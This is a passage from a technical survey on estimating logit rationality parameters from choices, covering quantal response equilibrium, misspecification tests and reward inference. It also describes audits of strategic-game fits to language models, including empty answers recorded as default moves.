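In the middle two blocks, play was close to a logit equilibrium and the two methods agree. In the last block, the equilibrium method estimates perfect rationality and the plug-in method estimates none. Column played Left 28.5% of the time, which made Up the better option for Row, but Row played Up only 45.5% of the time. That made Left slightly better for Column, who mostly played Right. Both players earned less than they would have by choosing at random against the same opponent, so the plug-in estimate is zero. The equilibrium method gives the opposite result because the frequencies are closer to Nash play than to any noisier equilibrium. The block has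 only four periods, so neither estimate is good evidence about these players.

The plug-in result does not come only from the short record. In the original payoffs, the players' combined advantage over random choice, per round, is

(p − ½)(5q − 1) + (q − ½)(1 − 2p) = 3q(p − ½)

where p and q are now the observed frequencies. The plug-in estimate is therefore positive only if Row plays Up more than half the time. Two perfectly rational players in the Nash equilibrium would play Up with probability one half, and chance would put the observed frequency below one half in about half of all records. The plug-in method would report λ̂ = 0 for those records, however long they were. In most of the others it would report a large number.

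The plug-in method's estimates can be too low or too high, depending on the game. For one family of symmetric games, Bland and Turocy prove that plug-in estimates are lower than equilibrium estimates when the players gain by coordinating, unless both players' frequencies are the same. In other games of the family, where both players do very badly if both choose the inferior option, the plug-in estimates are higher. In matching pennies, the direction of the error depends on the data.

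The plug-in method also loses precision, because an error in an opponent's frequency becomes an error in the payoffs. If Column's true probability of Left is 22% but Column plays Left in 25% of the observed choices, Up's estimated advantage rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and the estimate of λ from Row's choices falls from 5.2 to 2.1. The table gives approximate standard errors for the matching-pennies game when each player has λ = 5 and makes 1,000 choices.

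| Method | Standard error of λ̂ |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium likelihood | 0.68 |
| Plug-in, allowing for errors in the frequencies | 0.92 |
| Plug-in, usual formula 1/√V | 0.27 |

The usual formula is wrong here because it treats the estimated payoffs as known, which makes the less precise method look more precise. A bootstrap avoids this mistake if the observer recomputes both the frequencies and the payoffs for every new sample. Even the equilibrium method gives a wide interval from 2,000 choices, because the equilibrium changes very little with λ when λ is high.

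Researchers mostly choose the plug-in method because it is fast. Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu introduced it in 2005 for auctions, where each type of bidder can make many possible bids. It calculates the expected payoffs once, then searches for the single peak of the likelihood. The equilibrium method has to solve the game repeatedly. McKelvey and Palfrey did this with a grid, which has numerical problems when λ is large. Another approach repeatedly computes each player's response to the other's last response, but it is only guaranteed to converge when λ is small.

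Bland and Turocy recommend tracing the equilibrium as a curve. The program starts from random play at λ = 0, where the solution is known, finds the curve's direction, takes a short step and corrects the result. Checking the likelihood along the way adds almost no computation. Finding the direction takes the most computation because it requires the effect of every strategy's probability on the expected payoff of every other strategy. This takes a fraction of a second in a game where each player has two options, but it can be slow with many players or strategies. Tracing from random play can also miss equilibria, such as the ones in which both drivers usually keep left. Those lie on separate curves that turn back on themselves, so the program can't follow them just by raising λ.

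Gambit, a free game-theory package, offers both methods. Its tutorial *Quantal response equilibria* reproduces McKelvey and Palfrey's estimate for the first block of Ochs's data. According to Gambit's documentation, the plug-in version ignores the equilibrium condition and treats the game as a collection of independent decision problems. For small games, there is little reason to use the plug-in version except as a check. For large games, the observer can simulate players with a known λ in a smaller version of the game and measure the error in the plug-in estimate.

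### Can quantal response equilibrium fit anything?

Quantal response equilibrium became popular because it often fits experimental data much better than Nash equilibrium. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, argued that a good fit may be weak evidence for the model. The general definition adds a random error to each option's payoff without specifying the errors' distribution. They proved that an observer who can choose the distribution can make the model reproduce any set of choice probabilities in any single game, as long as every option has a positive probability.

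For two options, the proof constructs errors that produce the observed choice frequencies. Suppose Up is worth 1 less than Down, but Row plays Up 90% of the time. Let Up's error be +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, and let Down have no error. The average error is zero, as the definition requires. When Up's error is +1.5, Up looks better than Down by 0.5 and Row chooses it, so Row plays Up 90% of the time. Replacing 0.9 with any other frequency, and adjusting −13.5 to keep the average at zero, makes Row play Up at that frequency. The same construction works for every player, so the probabilities form an equilibrium.

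These errors are independent but have different distributions. Haile and colleagues also construct errors that have identical distributions but depend on each other. Requiring only one of these properties therefore rules out nothing. The logit rule requires both, which does restrict the model.

In the matching-pennies game, the logit rule with a shared λ allows only the pairs of frequencies (Up, Left) on one curve, which runs from (50%, 50%) through the values in the earlier table to (50%, 20%). Most possible pairs are far from this curve, so a close fit is informative. If the observer estimates a separate λ for each player, the model fits every pair in which Up is above 50% and Left is between 20% and 50%. These make up 15% of all possible pairs, so a close fit is less informative than with a shared λ. Haile and colleagues note that McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found that a shared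 λ did not fit their data from similar games and proposed separate ones.

Even the shared logit rule can be a weak restriction. Haile and colleagues discuss a game in which each player has three options, one of which becomes unattractive as soon as the opponent makes occasional mistakes. Above a certain λ, the logit equilibrium gives that option almost no probability. As λ varies, the other two can split the remaining probability in almost any proportion, provided that a particular one gets at least half. Nearly any sensible model would make the same prediction. Haile and colleagues suggest plotting the full range of outcomes that the model allows in a game before treating a good fit as evidence.

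*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) responded to an earlier draft of the critique by placing conditions on the choice probabilities instead of on the errors. Every option must have a probability above zero, and the probabilities must change smoothly with the payoffs. Raising an option's expected payoff, with the others held fixed, must raise its probability. Of any two options, the one with the higher expected payoff must also have the higher probability.

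The last condition alone excludes Haile and colleagues' example, in which Row usually takes the worse option. In matching pennies, it allows the same 15% of pairs as two separate λs, except at the edges. The first three blocks of Ochs's data meet it, but the last does not. *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations* (Liu and Maccheroni, 2023) points out that Goeree and colleagues' definition describes players who make mistakes, whereas the original definition, which adds random errors to the payoffs, describes players who always choose what is best for them.

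A stronger test compares several games. If the distribution of errors stays the same when the payoffs change, a player must not choose an option less often when its advantage increases. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2018) turns this into a statistical test that does not assume logit errors, and applies it to laboratory data from a series of matching-pennies games with different payoffs. The pooled data failed the test, but more than half of the participants passed it individually. Pooling mixes people who may have different error distributions, so the pooled data can fail even if each person is consistent. But each person made far fewer choices than the whole group, so passing individually is weaker evidence.

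Quantal response equilibrium also assumes that players predict each other correctly, which the logit rule by itself does not. Liu and Maccheroni study players who know the distribution of errors and know that everyone else is rational, but have to work out the rest by reasoning. In a matching-pennies game with a prize of 9 in place of 4 and λ = 5, this reasoning rules out almost nothing. Players would need experience, or some other source of correct beliefs, to reach the equilibrium. An observer who fits an equilibrium to people's first attempt at a game may therefore mistake wrong beliefs for noise.

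### Estimating payoffs from play

An observer who knows λ can use the same equations to find a missing payoff. Suppose Row's prize x at (Up, Left) is unknown. Solving Row's equation for it gives

x = [1 − q + (1/λ) log(p/(1 − p))] / q

When Row plays Up 62.6% of the time, Column plays Left 22% of the time and λ = 5, the estimate of Row's unknown payoff is 4.01, close to the true value of 4. Assuming Nash equilibrium removes the term with λ and lowers the estimate to 3.55, while assuming λ = 0.37 raises it to 9.9. Column's payoffs are known here, so the observer can first estimate λ from Column's choices instead of guessing it.

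Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, tested this approach on data from an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, in which groups of people played one of twelve games, with two options per player, for 200 periods. For each of the 108 sessions, Noti hid the eight payoffs one at a time and estimated the hidden payoff from how often, on average, the players chose each option. The payoffs ranged from 0 to 22.

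| Method | Root mean squared error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 69% |
| Logit equilibrium, λ = 1.05 | 2.82 | 83% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 85% |
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 81% |

In the action-sampling model, players choose the best response to a small sample of their opponents' past actions. Quantal regret assumes that players tend towards actions they would regret less over the whole session. The logit method was usually close, but some large errors raised its root mean squared error. It also had an advantage, because λ = 1.05 was the value that best fit these same games with every payoff known, including those Noti had hidden. An observer who did not know the payoffs could not have obtained λ this way.

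Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, estimated λ and an unknown value v together. Participants played 24 unfamiliar games with three options each and saw only the points they could win. Afterwards, the researchers split every payoff into a number of units of an imaginary good, worth v each, and a payment in money, and tried to recover v from the choices. Because they had chosen v themselves, they could measure the estimate's error and repeat the exercise on the same choices with different values of v.

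The payments make this possible, as they did for the households in Landolt and colleagues' electricity grid. When Chui and colleagues removed the payments, some estimates of v were wrong by a factor of ten.

With the payments, the plug-in logit equilibrium recovered v with an average error of 10% to 14%. An approximation to Nash equilibrium was off by 20% when v was 80 and by more than 1,000% when v was 5. The most accurate models, with errors of about 5% to 8%, assumed that some players ignore their opponents and follow simple rules, such as favouring the option with the highest possible payoff. Because these rules depend on payoffs, the choices of players who use them still provide information about v. Adding players who choose completely at random usually made the logit equilibrium less accurate.

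Chui and colleagues also compared the plug-in and equilibrium likelihoods for a model that included rule-followers. The two gave almost the same v (for example, 79.2 and 78.3 when the true value was 80) but different values of λ. Across the five values of v, the equilibrium estimates of λ ranged from 0.27 to 0.49, and the plug-in estimates from 0.017 to 0.244. Splitting the payoffs differently does not change the games people played or their choices, so λ should have been about the same each time. The plug-in likelihood also put the share of rule-followers at about half, compared with more than 80% for the equilibrium likelihood. A model can therefore recover players' payoffs without giving a clear estimate of λ.

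## Testing whether one temperature describes the agent

Maximum likelihood returns a β for any record of choices, whether or not the agent follows the logit rule. A log-likelihood with a single sharp peak shows that one β fits better than any other, but that β may still fit badly. If no β reproduces how the agent chooses, the model is misspecified.

Suppose half the people in a large group always pick the better of two options, and the other half pick at random. The group then picks the better option 75% of the time, whatever the payoff gap. The logit rule matches this share when β times the gap equals log 3, so fitting each gap separately gives a β̂ of 1.10 per dollar at a gap of $1 and 0.27 at a gap of $4. Each log-likelihood is strictly concave, and each fit reproduces the 75% share exactly. Yet neither estimate describes anyone in the group, since half have an infinite β and half have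 a β of zero.

If the record contains equal numbers of choices at the two gaps, the single best β is 0.33.

| Gap | Share picking the better option | β̂ from this gap alone | Share predicted by β = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 75% | 1.10 | 58% |
| $4 | 75% | 0.27 | 79% |

Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) showed that maximum likelihood estimates still converge to a definite limit when the model is misspecified. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short argument for what that limit is. As the number of recorded choices grows, the average log-likelihood per choice approaches a constant minus the relative entropy between the agent's real choice probabilities and the model's. The estimate therefore converges to the β that minimizes this relative entropy.

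Under the logit rule, the maximum-likelihood β makes the model's expected payoff equal the agent's actual average payoff. In the example, the model predicts too few good choices at $1, by 16.7 percentage points, and too many at $4, by 4.2 points. Each good choice at $4 is worth four times as much, so the two errors cancel in dollars. Checking only the average payoff will therefore show a perfect match.

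The limit also depends on which decisions the observer records. With nine $1 decisions for every $4 decision, β̂ would converge to 0.69 instead of 0.33, although the people are the same. If the logit rule were right, the mix of decisions would affect only the precision of the estimate.

Misspecification also invalidates the usual standard error, 1/√V. The lecture notes replace it with the "sandwich" estimator. For β, this is the square root of the sum of squared differences between obtained and expected payoff, all divided by V. With 100 choices at each gap, the standard error rises only from 0.059 to 0.063. The corrected standard error measures the precision of the 0.33 estimate, and it can be small even when 0.33 does not describe any agent.

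### Changing the stakes

The example suggests a first test, which is to fit β separately at different stakes and compare the results. With 75 good choices out of 100 at each gap, fitting two βs instead of one raises the log-likelihood by 6.6. The usual cut-off for one extra parameter is 1.92, so these 200 choices are enough to reject a constant β.

With more than two gaps, the observer can plot the log odds of choosing the better option against the gap. The logit rule predicts a straight line through the origin with slope β. For the half-random group, the line is flat at 1.10. An agent with occasional lapses produces a curve that rises and then levels off. A line that misses the origin means something other than payoff affects the choice, such as the order of the options.

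The test can fail because the choice rule is wrong or because the payoffs are wrong, and a failure does not show which. For example, if the second thousand dollars matters less to the agent than the first, β per dollar will fall as the stakes rise, even if the agent follows the logit rule exactly in its own units of value.

### Held-out choices and near-duplicates

Another check is to fit the model to part of the record and score its predictions on the rest by their average log-likelihood per choice. Assigning probability 0.5 to each of two options scores −0.69. A useful comparison is a frequency model, which ignores the size of the payoffs and predicts that the agent will pick the better option as often as it did in the part used for fitting.

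For the half-random group, the result depends heavily on how the observer divides the record. If both parts contain the same mix of gaps, the logit rule scores about −0.60 in a long record, worse than the frequency model's −0.56 but better than a coin toss. If the observer instead fits β to the $1 choices and tests it on the $4 choices, the logit rule predicts 98.8% good choices and scores −1.11, far worse than a coin toss. Holding out whole kinds of decision is therefore the harder test, and the more relevant one for an observer who wants to use β in new situations.

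Another check is to add a near-duplicate of one of the poorer options to the menu. As with the second $2 card in the card game, β̂ rises if the agent treats the two options as one but the observer counts them separately. If the estimates with and without the near-duplicate differ by more than chance would explain, the logit rule does not describe the agent.

### Nested choices

An agent that fails the duplicate test may be choosing between groups of options first. Mai and Sinha (2022), in *Choices Are Not Independent*, brought this idea to security games, where a defender guards targets against an attacker. They have in mind poachers facing thousands of possible locations in a large forest, who might first choose a region and then a place within it. In the nested logit model, the probability of option j in group n is

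P(j) = [Wₙ^σ / Σₘ Wₘ^σ] · exp(βuⱼ) / Wₙ

where Wₙ is the sum of exp(βu) over the options in group n. Mai and Sinha let σ differ between groups, but a single value between 0 and 1 is enough to show how it works.

With σ = 1, the formula reduces to the logit rule. In McFadden's example of a pony and two bicycles, all equally attractive, the agent then chooses a bicycle two thirds of the time. This share falls to 59% at σ = 0.5 and to half at σ = 0. The log odds between two options are β times their payoff difference if the options share a group, but σβ times that difference if each is alone in its group. An agent with σ below 1 therefore has two inverse temperatures, and a single β cannot describe both.

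The fitting problem stays manageable. The logarithm of the choice probability is

βuⱼ − (1 − σ) log Wₙ − log Σₘ exp(σ log Wₘ)

Each log W is convex in β, so for any fixed σ between 0 and 1 the expression is a straight line minus two convex functions. The log-likelihood is therefore concave in β, and the observer can solve for β at each σ on a grid. A clearly better fit at some σ below 1 than at σ = 1 is evidence against the plain logit rule.

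In Mai and Sinha's simulations, a defender who ignored the grouping did significantly worse than one who allowed for it. However, the simulated attackers followed the nested model, with σ drawn at random between 0.5 and 1, so the simulations don't test whether real attackers use groups.

### Separate fits by person, period and state

*Homogeneity Bias* points out that most experimenters estimate one logit parameter from a pool of subjects, although people probably differ. Pooling also biases the estimate. In the mixture example, the two agents' separate estimates are 2.20 and 0.41, which average 1.30, but their pooled estimate is only 1.10. The choice probability flattens as β rises, so the noisier agent lowers the pooled share more than the precise one raises it.

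Fitting each person separately is difficult with short records, because some estimates will be infinite. The spread in how many good choices each person makes gives a simpler test. If everyone in the half-random group had β = 1.10 and made 20 choices at a gap of $1, the number of good choices would have a standard deviation of 1.9 across people. The actual standard deviation would be about 5.2, because half the group would make 20 good choices and the rest about 10.

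*Adversaries Wising Up* (Dehghani Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues, 2016) compared pooled and separate fits in a game about crime on a metro system. About 190 people repeatedly chose which of six stations to attack, knowing the rewards, the travel times and how often officers patrolled each station. Fitting all the players together gave λ = 0.41. Fitting them in three groups, based on how often they moved between stations, gave 1.28 for those who rarely moved, 0.69 for the middle group and 0.07 for those who moved most.

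These differences partly reflect how the researchers formed the groups. How often players moved had a correlation of −0.9 with the expected payoffs of the stations they attacked, so sorting players by movement nearly sorted them by the quality of their choices. Sorting by quality of choice produces different λs even among people who differ only by luck. A fairer test would sort players by their first 25 choices and fit λ to the rest. The separate fits also did not clearly improve prediction. The typical error in predicted attack probabilities for new players was 0.25 for the pooled model and between 0.25 and 0.33 within the groups.

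The estimated λ also rose over successive blocks of ten choices, as players learned where the officers were. A λ fitted to the whole session would understate how well the players chose by the end.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes replacing the constant β with a function β(s) of the agent's state, since a driver, for example, may be precise on an empty road and erratic at a busy junction. Lerner makes β(s) a weighted sum of state features and wants to infer the weights together with the agent's goals. Lerner acknowledges that this is impossible from one person's behaviour, because β(s) and the payoff appear only as a product. The proposal therefore assumes several people who share a goal but differ in skill. Lerner recovered the parameters of a simulated agent in a small grid world but did not run the planned experiments on human data.

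The idea is easier to apply when the observer knows the payoffs. If β(s) = a + b·x(s), where x might be the number of cars at the junction, the log odds between two options are

a(uᵢ − uⱼ) + b·x(s)(uᵢ − uⱼ)

This is a logit model with two features, the payoff and the payoff multiplied by x, so its log-likelihood is concave in a and b. If b is clearly different from zero, β varies with the state. The same method works with the time on a chess player's clock or the round number in place of x.

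### How stable is λ in people?

Games can test whether λ stays the same when the stakes change, because multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged but changes the logit equilibrium. In the lopsided matching-pennies game, if both players have λ = 1, the row player chooses Up 72% of the time and the column player chooses Left 39% of the time. If the payoffs rise fivefold and λ stays the same, these shares should fall to 63% and 22%.

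McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, tested predictions of this kind in a set of asymmetric games with two options per player. Their data gave little support to the predicted effects of payoff size, and also led them to propose separate λs for different players. The result is evidence against estimating λ in dollar units at small stakes and applying it at large ones.

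Some researchers instead assume that λ stays constant after they rescale the payoffs. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), which models competition between providers of AI services, cites estimates of λ between 4 and 16 from experiments on people, with payoffs normalised to between 0 and 1. A typical user in its model values the service at about half a cent, so the paper divides by 0.005 to get a range of 800 to 3,200 per dollar. Its main analysis uses 1,000. At that value, a one-cent difference multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The conversion implies that the same person would have a much smaller β per dollar when choosing between larger prizes, so it is sensible only if people respond to relative rather than absolute stakes.

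An agent's wrong beliefs can also make λ look unstable. Suppose Row in the matching-pennies game plays Up 90% of the time. In any logit equilibrium with a shared λ, Row plays Up at most about 73% of the time. If Row expects Column to choose at random, Up's advantage is 1.5 and λ̂ is 1.46. But if Column actually plays Left 22% of the time and the observer assumes that Row knows this, the advantage is only 0.1 and λ̂ is 22.

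In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) used ten published data sets to compare models that treat beliefs differently. They fitted each model to part of the data and scored it on the rest. In one model, quantal level-k, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players apply the logit rule to the belief that everyone else is at level 0, and level-2 players apply it to a belief about level-1 players. This model predicted best on the combined data and best or nearly best on each data set, ahead of quantal response equilibrium. They concluded that noisy choice and limited reasoning about others are separate phenomena, and that a good model needs both.

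The parameter values that gave quantal level-k its best predictions were inconsistent with what those parameters are supposed to represent. A simpler model predicted better and had more plausible parameters. This inconsistency matters when an observer wants to use λ to describe a player rather than only to forecast play.

### An audit of language models

Researchers have also fitted λ to language models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, checked and corrected their own earlier fits against the raw transcripts. Their data cover 1,855 games that seven models played in February 2026. The games were a bluffing game called Strategic Claim, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two word games and an auction.

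In Strategic Claim, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least as high. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim that reaches it. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, or each earns 1 if they tie. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, while a player who makes a false accusation loses 2 points and the accused gains 2.

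Pechon-Elkins and Chun could estimate λ for five of the models. They also scored predictions on games they had left out of the fit, but only predictions of whether a player with a private number of 3 or less bluffed. The last two columns give the average log-likelihood per decision. A coin toss scores −0.693.

| Model | λ̂ (95% interval) | Bluff rate | Fixed bluff rate | Logit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
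| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 (0.93 to 1.31) | 11% | −0.363 | −0.693 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 (0.73 to 1.00) | 29% | −0.605 | −0.693 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 (0.70 to 0.86) | 71% | −0.608 | −0.680 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 (0.56 to 0.68) | 63% | −0.650 | −0.691 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 (0.47 to 0.58) | 73% | −0.620 | −0.693 |

A fixed bluff rate predicted every model's decisions better than the logit rule did, and the logit rule barely improved on a coin toss. The table still seems to rank the models clearly, because the intervals are narrow and most of them do not overlap. The λ̂ in the second column was fitted to all claims at all private numbers. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted λ only to the decision whether to bluff, it fell to zero for almost every model.

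One reason is that the payoffs in the fit were not the payoffs of the game. For a player who expects a challenge with probability γ, the fitted model valued a bluff to the number c at

(1 − γ)(c + 2) − 4γ

and an honest claim of v at v + 0.6γ. This index came from an earlier description of the game, in which the claimed number itself paid out. At γ = 0.4, raising a bluff from 5 to 6 gains 0.6 points in the index. In the real game, the higher bluff gains something only if the opponent also claimed 5 or 6, and it may provoke a challenge that a claim of 5 would have avoided.

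The index also implies that a given bluff becomes less attractive as the private number rises, because honesty has a higher payoff. Claude Haiku instead bluffed more often as its number rose, 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3. No positive λ can reproduce that pattern with this index.

The two missing models are Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5-mini. Both reason at length before they answer, and the experiment limited each response to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). The models often used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The program that read the answers recorded a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5, as if the model had chosen them. This happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 rounds and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew both estimates because the estimates reflected the program's default values rather than the models' choices.

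Kimi K2 had also received λ̂ = 1.10 in the prisoner's dilemma, where the program recorded an empty answer as a decision to defect. Of its 1,920 answers, 1,498 were empty, so the researchers withdrew that estimate too. The defaults produced another false result in Strategic Claim, where the program recorded an empty answer as a claim of 1, which is never a bluff. This lowered the overall bluff rate in the last two rounds to 34%, compared with 52% among real answers. In the first version of the paper, the researchers mistook the lower rate for convergence to equilibrium.

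For the other six models, λ̂ in the prisoner's dilemma was zero, the lowest possible value, with one-sided upper bounds of 0.002 or less. Yet their choices were far from random. GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest λ̂ in the other game, cooperated 99.5% of the time. An estimate of zero means only that a model's choices scored no higher on the observer's index than random choices would have.

Simulation did not reveal these problems. Pechon-Elkins and Chun generated artificial players with known λs and recovered the values with almost no bias when they used 18 or more games. But the artificial players followed the same index as the fitted model, so the simulation tested the estimator and not the payoffs.

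The wording of the instructions also affected how often GPT-4o-mini bluffed. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same incentives in different language, its bluff rate rose from 8% to 67% with more formal wording and 65% with more minimal wording, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. An agent that responds only to payoffs would behave the same under each wording. The reworded instructions also displayed the range of permitted claims more prominently, so we can't tell which change raised the bluff rate.

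### Sampling temperature

A language model assigns a score to each possible next token, and the software picks a token with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the sampling temperature. This is the logit choice rule applied to tokens.

Suppose a model answers with a single letter, and its scores for two letters differ by κ times the payoff gap. The log odds of the better option are then κ/τ times the gap, so

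β̂ = κ/τ

Halving τ doubles β̂ without any change in the model's scores. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the model always gives the higher-scoring answer, and β̂ becomes infinite if that answer is always the better option. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the random choice of earlier tokens can also change the answer, so halving τ may not double β̂.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected all their main data at τ = 1 and say their estimates are valid only at that setting. They also ran Claude Haiku at four sampling temperatures. It bluffed 57% of the time at τ = 0.3, 65% at 0.5, 50% at 0.7 and 55% at 1. These rates show no trend, but ten games at each setting are too few to rule one out. An observer would need the token probabilities to separate the model's preferences from the sampling noise, and could then compute κ directly from them.

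### Other fits to language models

In 2025, Jingru Jia and colleagues fitted a related model, truncated quantal response equilibrium, to 22 language models in 13 one-shot games. In this model, players can reason to different depths and underestimate how well others respond to payoffs. Different models of behaviour fitted different language models best. Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn that such differences may reflect only how often each language model favours a particular action, or faults in the recording software. They say a comparison needs a rival model that chooses each action at a fixed frequency, and a check that every recorded move was a real answer. Jia and colleagues covered far more language models and games, but without those two controls their fits are weaker evidence that the language models differ in strategic reasoning.

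In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) tested four open-weight models on all 144 games with two players, two options each and payoffs ranked from 1 to 4. For each game, they identified the action that game theory recommends and computed its advantage against an opponent who chooses at random. They then fitted a logit curve to how often each model took the recommended action, with λ measuring how strongly the model responded to this advantage. For three of the models, λ was about twice the human value. The fourth, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS, took the recommended action most often, but its λ was in the human range.

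GPT-OSS often took the recommended action even when it was the worse choice against a random opponent. A fit that assumes a random opponent treats these choices as noise. When Ferraz and colleagues fitted a quantal level-k model instead, GPT-OSS had a depth of about 2 and the most deterministic choices of the four models, while people and the other three models were near level 1. In this second fit, λ was hard to estimate when choices were nearly deterministic, so the researchers reported the average probability of each agent's most likely action.

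Averaging over prompts can make more recent models' choices look random when they are not. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, play matching pennies with imaginary prizes. Foster wrote each game in 12 versions that varied the actions' letters and order. When the two actions were equally good against a random opponent, each model chose each action about half the time, as the logit rule predicts. But the models were not choosing at random. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 picked whichever action came first in all 1,440 replies. The split was even because each action came first in half the versions. Fitting each version separately would have revealed this.

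Foster also varied the stakes, with a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000. A tenfold increase changed each model's average choice share by at most 4.4 percentage points. If a model's choices stay the same when the stakes rise tenfold, its β̂ per dollar falls tenfold. An observer who measured β in the $10 game and used it in the $1,000 game would then predict far too few mistakes.

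## Using the estimate to infer goals

In most of the examples so far, the observer knew the payoffs and estimated β. An observer with a trustworthy β̂ can also use it to infer unknown payoffs, for example to learn whether an office worker prefers coffee to tea.

### How β weighs the evidence

Each morning the worker takes coffee or tea from a machine. The observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that coffee is worth 1 unit more than tea to the worker or that the two are worth the same. The worker does prefer coffee and takes it on four mornings, but takes tea by mistake on the fifth.

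If the worker has no preference, each choice has a probability of one half. If the worker prefers coffee, the logit rule gives coffee a probability of 73.1% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. After each choice, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the worker prefers coffee by the choice's probability under that preference, divided by one half. The table shows the resulting probability that the worker prefers coffee.

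| | Read with β = 1 | Read with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any choices | 50% | 50% |
| After four coffees | 82% | 94% |
| After the tea | 71% | 17% |

Choosing tea once cuts the odds that the worker cares roughly in half at β = 1, but divides them by 75 at β = 5. Six coffees could not offset the larger drop, because each coffee at most doubles the odds. An observer who overestimates the worker's precision therefore takes one slip as good evidence that the worker doesn't care.

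More data would not help this observer. If the worker's true β is 1, about 27% of the choices will be tea, and the observer, who assumes β = 5, will become ever more certain that the worker has no preference. This happens because the observer considered only preferences of 1 and 0. A preference of 0.2 with β = 5 predicts the same choices as a preference of 1 with β = 1, so an observer who allowed for preferences between 0 and 1 would infer 0.2 and correctly conclude that the worker prefers coffee.

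Skalse and Abate prove more generally that assuming the wrong positive value of β still yields payoffs that rank every course of action as the true ones do, provided the observer knows the agent's choice probabilities in every state and considers all possible payoffs. Under the same conditions, assuming the wrong discount rate can yield payoffs with the wrong optimal plan. Errors in β matter when the record of choices is short or the list of candidate payoffs is restricted, and both are common in practice.

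### Fitting β before inferring the goal

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured that damage in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. In their simulations, a robot had to learn which colours of square a person liked in a grid. It could learn from demonstrations, in which the person steered through the grid, from comparisons between two paths, or from emergency stops, in which the person watched a planned path and chose where to end it. Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan had shown in 2020 that all three can be treated as logit choices from different sets of options. At the time, most researchers used the same β for every type of feedback, often 1.

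Ghosal and colleagues instead fitted β in a calibration phase. They gave the simulated person four known goals, collected five pieces of feedback for each and maximised the log-likelihood, as in the worked examples with fixed payoffs. The robot then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown goal and updated its probabilities for 1,000 candidate goals. The researchers scored the robot by how much value the person would lose if it acted on its average estimate of the goal.

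When the simulated person was very noisy, using the fitted β led to much smaller losses than assuming β = 1, and did about as well as using the true β. When the person was less noisy than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 did little harm. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise observers who are unsure of β to guess low.

Three propositions are meant to explain the asymmetry. The first is that if the person always chooses optimally, the true payoffs maximise the likelihood at every β, so a low β does no harm. However, the proof leaves out the sum over the menu, and the claim fails if another candidate set of payoffs gives the chosen option a larger lead over the alternatives. For example, if coffee is worth 1 unit more than tea, the hypothesis that it is worth 2 more gives each choice of coffee a higher probability. A weaker claim does hold, namely that the true payoffs never make an optimal choice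 less likely than random choice would.

The second proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as β rises. At β = 0 it learns nothing, and as β grows without limit it rules out every goal under which the person's choice was not the best. The proof covers these two extremes. Between them, confidence may not rise steadily if the person's choices conflict. For example, after the person chooses coffee four times and tea once, the observer's confidence is back at 50% when β is about 3.3.

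The third concerns mistakes. If a mistake lowers the person's payoff by d, its probability under the true payoffs is at most exp(−βd). For a mistake that lowers the payoff by 1 unit, this bound is 37% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5, so one mistake can nearly rule out the true goal when β is high. The bound falls steadily as β increases, but the probability itself may rise at first. In the card game, the probability of the $2 card rises from 33.3% at β = 0 to 34.6% at β = 0.23 and then falls.

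Real people also make systematic mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who cared mainly about the most intense moment of a path, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. Fitting β reduced the loss for the first two biases but not for optimism, where the fitted β varied so much between goals that a value from the calibration goals was a poor estimate for the next goal. A model of the actual bias often did far better than a fitted or unfitted β.

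The value of β also affects which question the robot should ask. When people are precise, asking for a demonstration is the most informative, because it picks out one path from many. When people are noisy, the robot learns little from most of those paths and more from a well-chosen comparison. In one simulation, β was 10 for comparisons and only 0.1 for demonstrations. A robot that assumed 1 for both asked the wrong questions, because 1 was too low for comparisons and too high for demonstrations.

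Seven people then took part in a user study in which slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β helped with demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose between the two. The study shows that the method can work outside a simulation, but it is too small to show how much the method typically helps.

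### Annotators of unequal reliability

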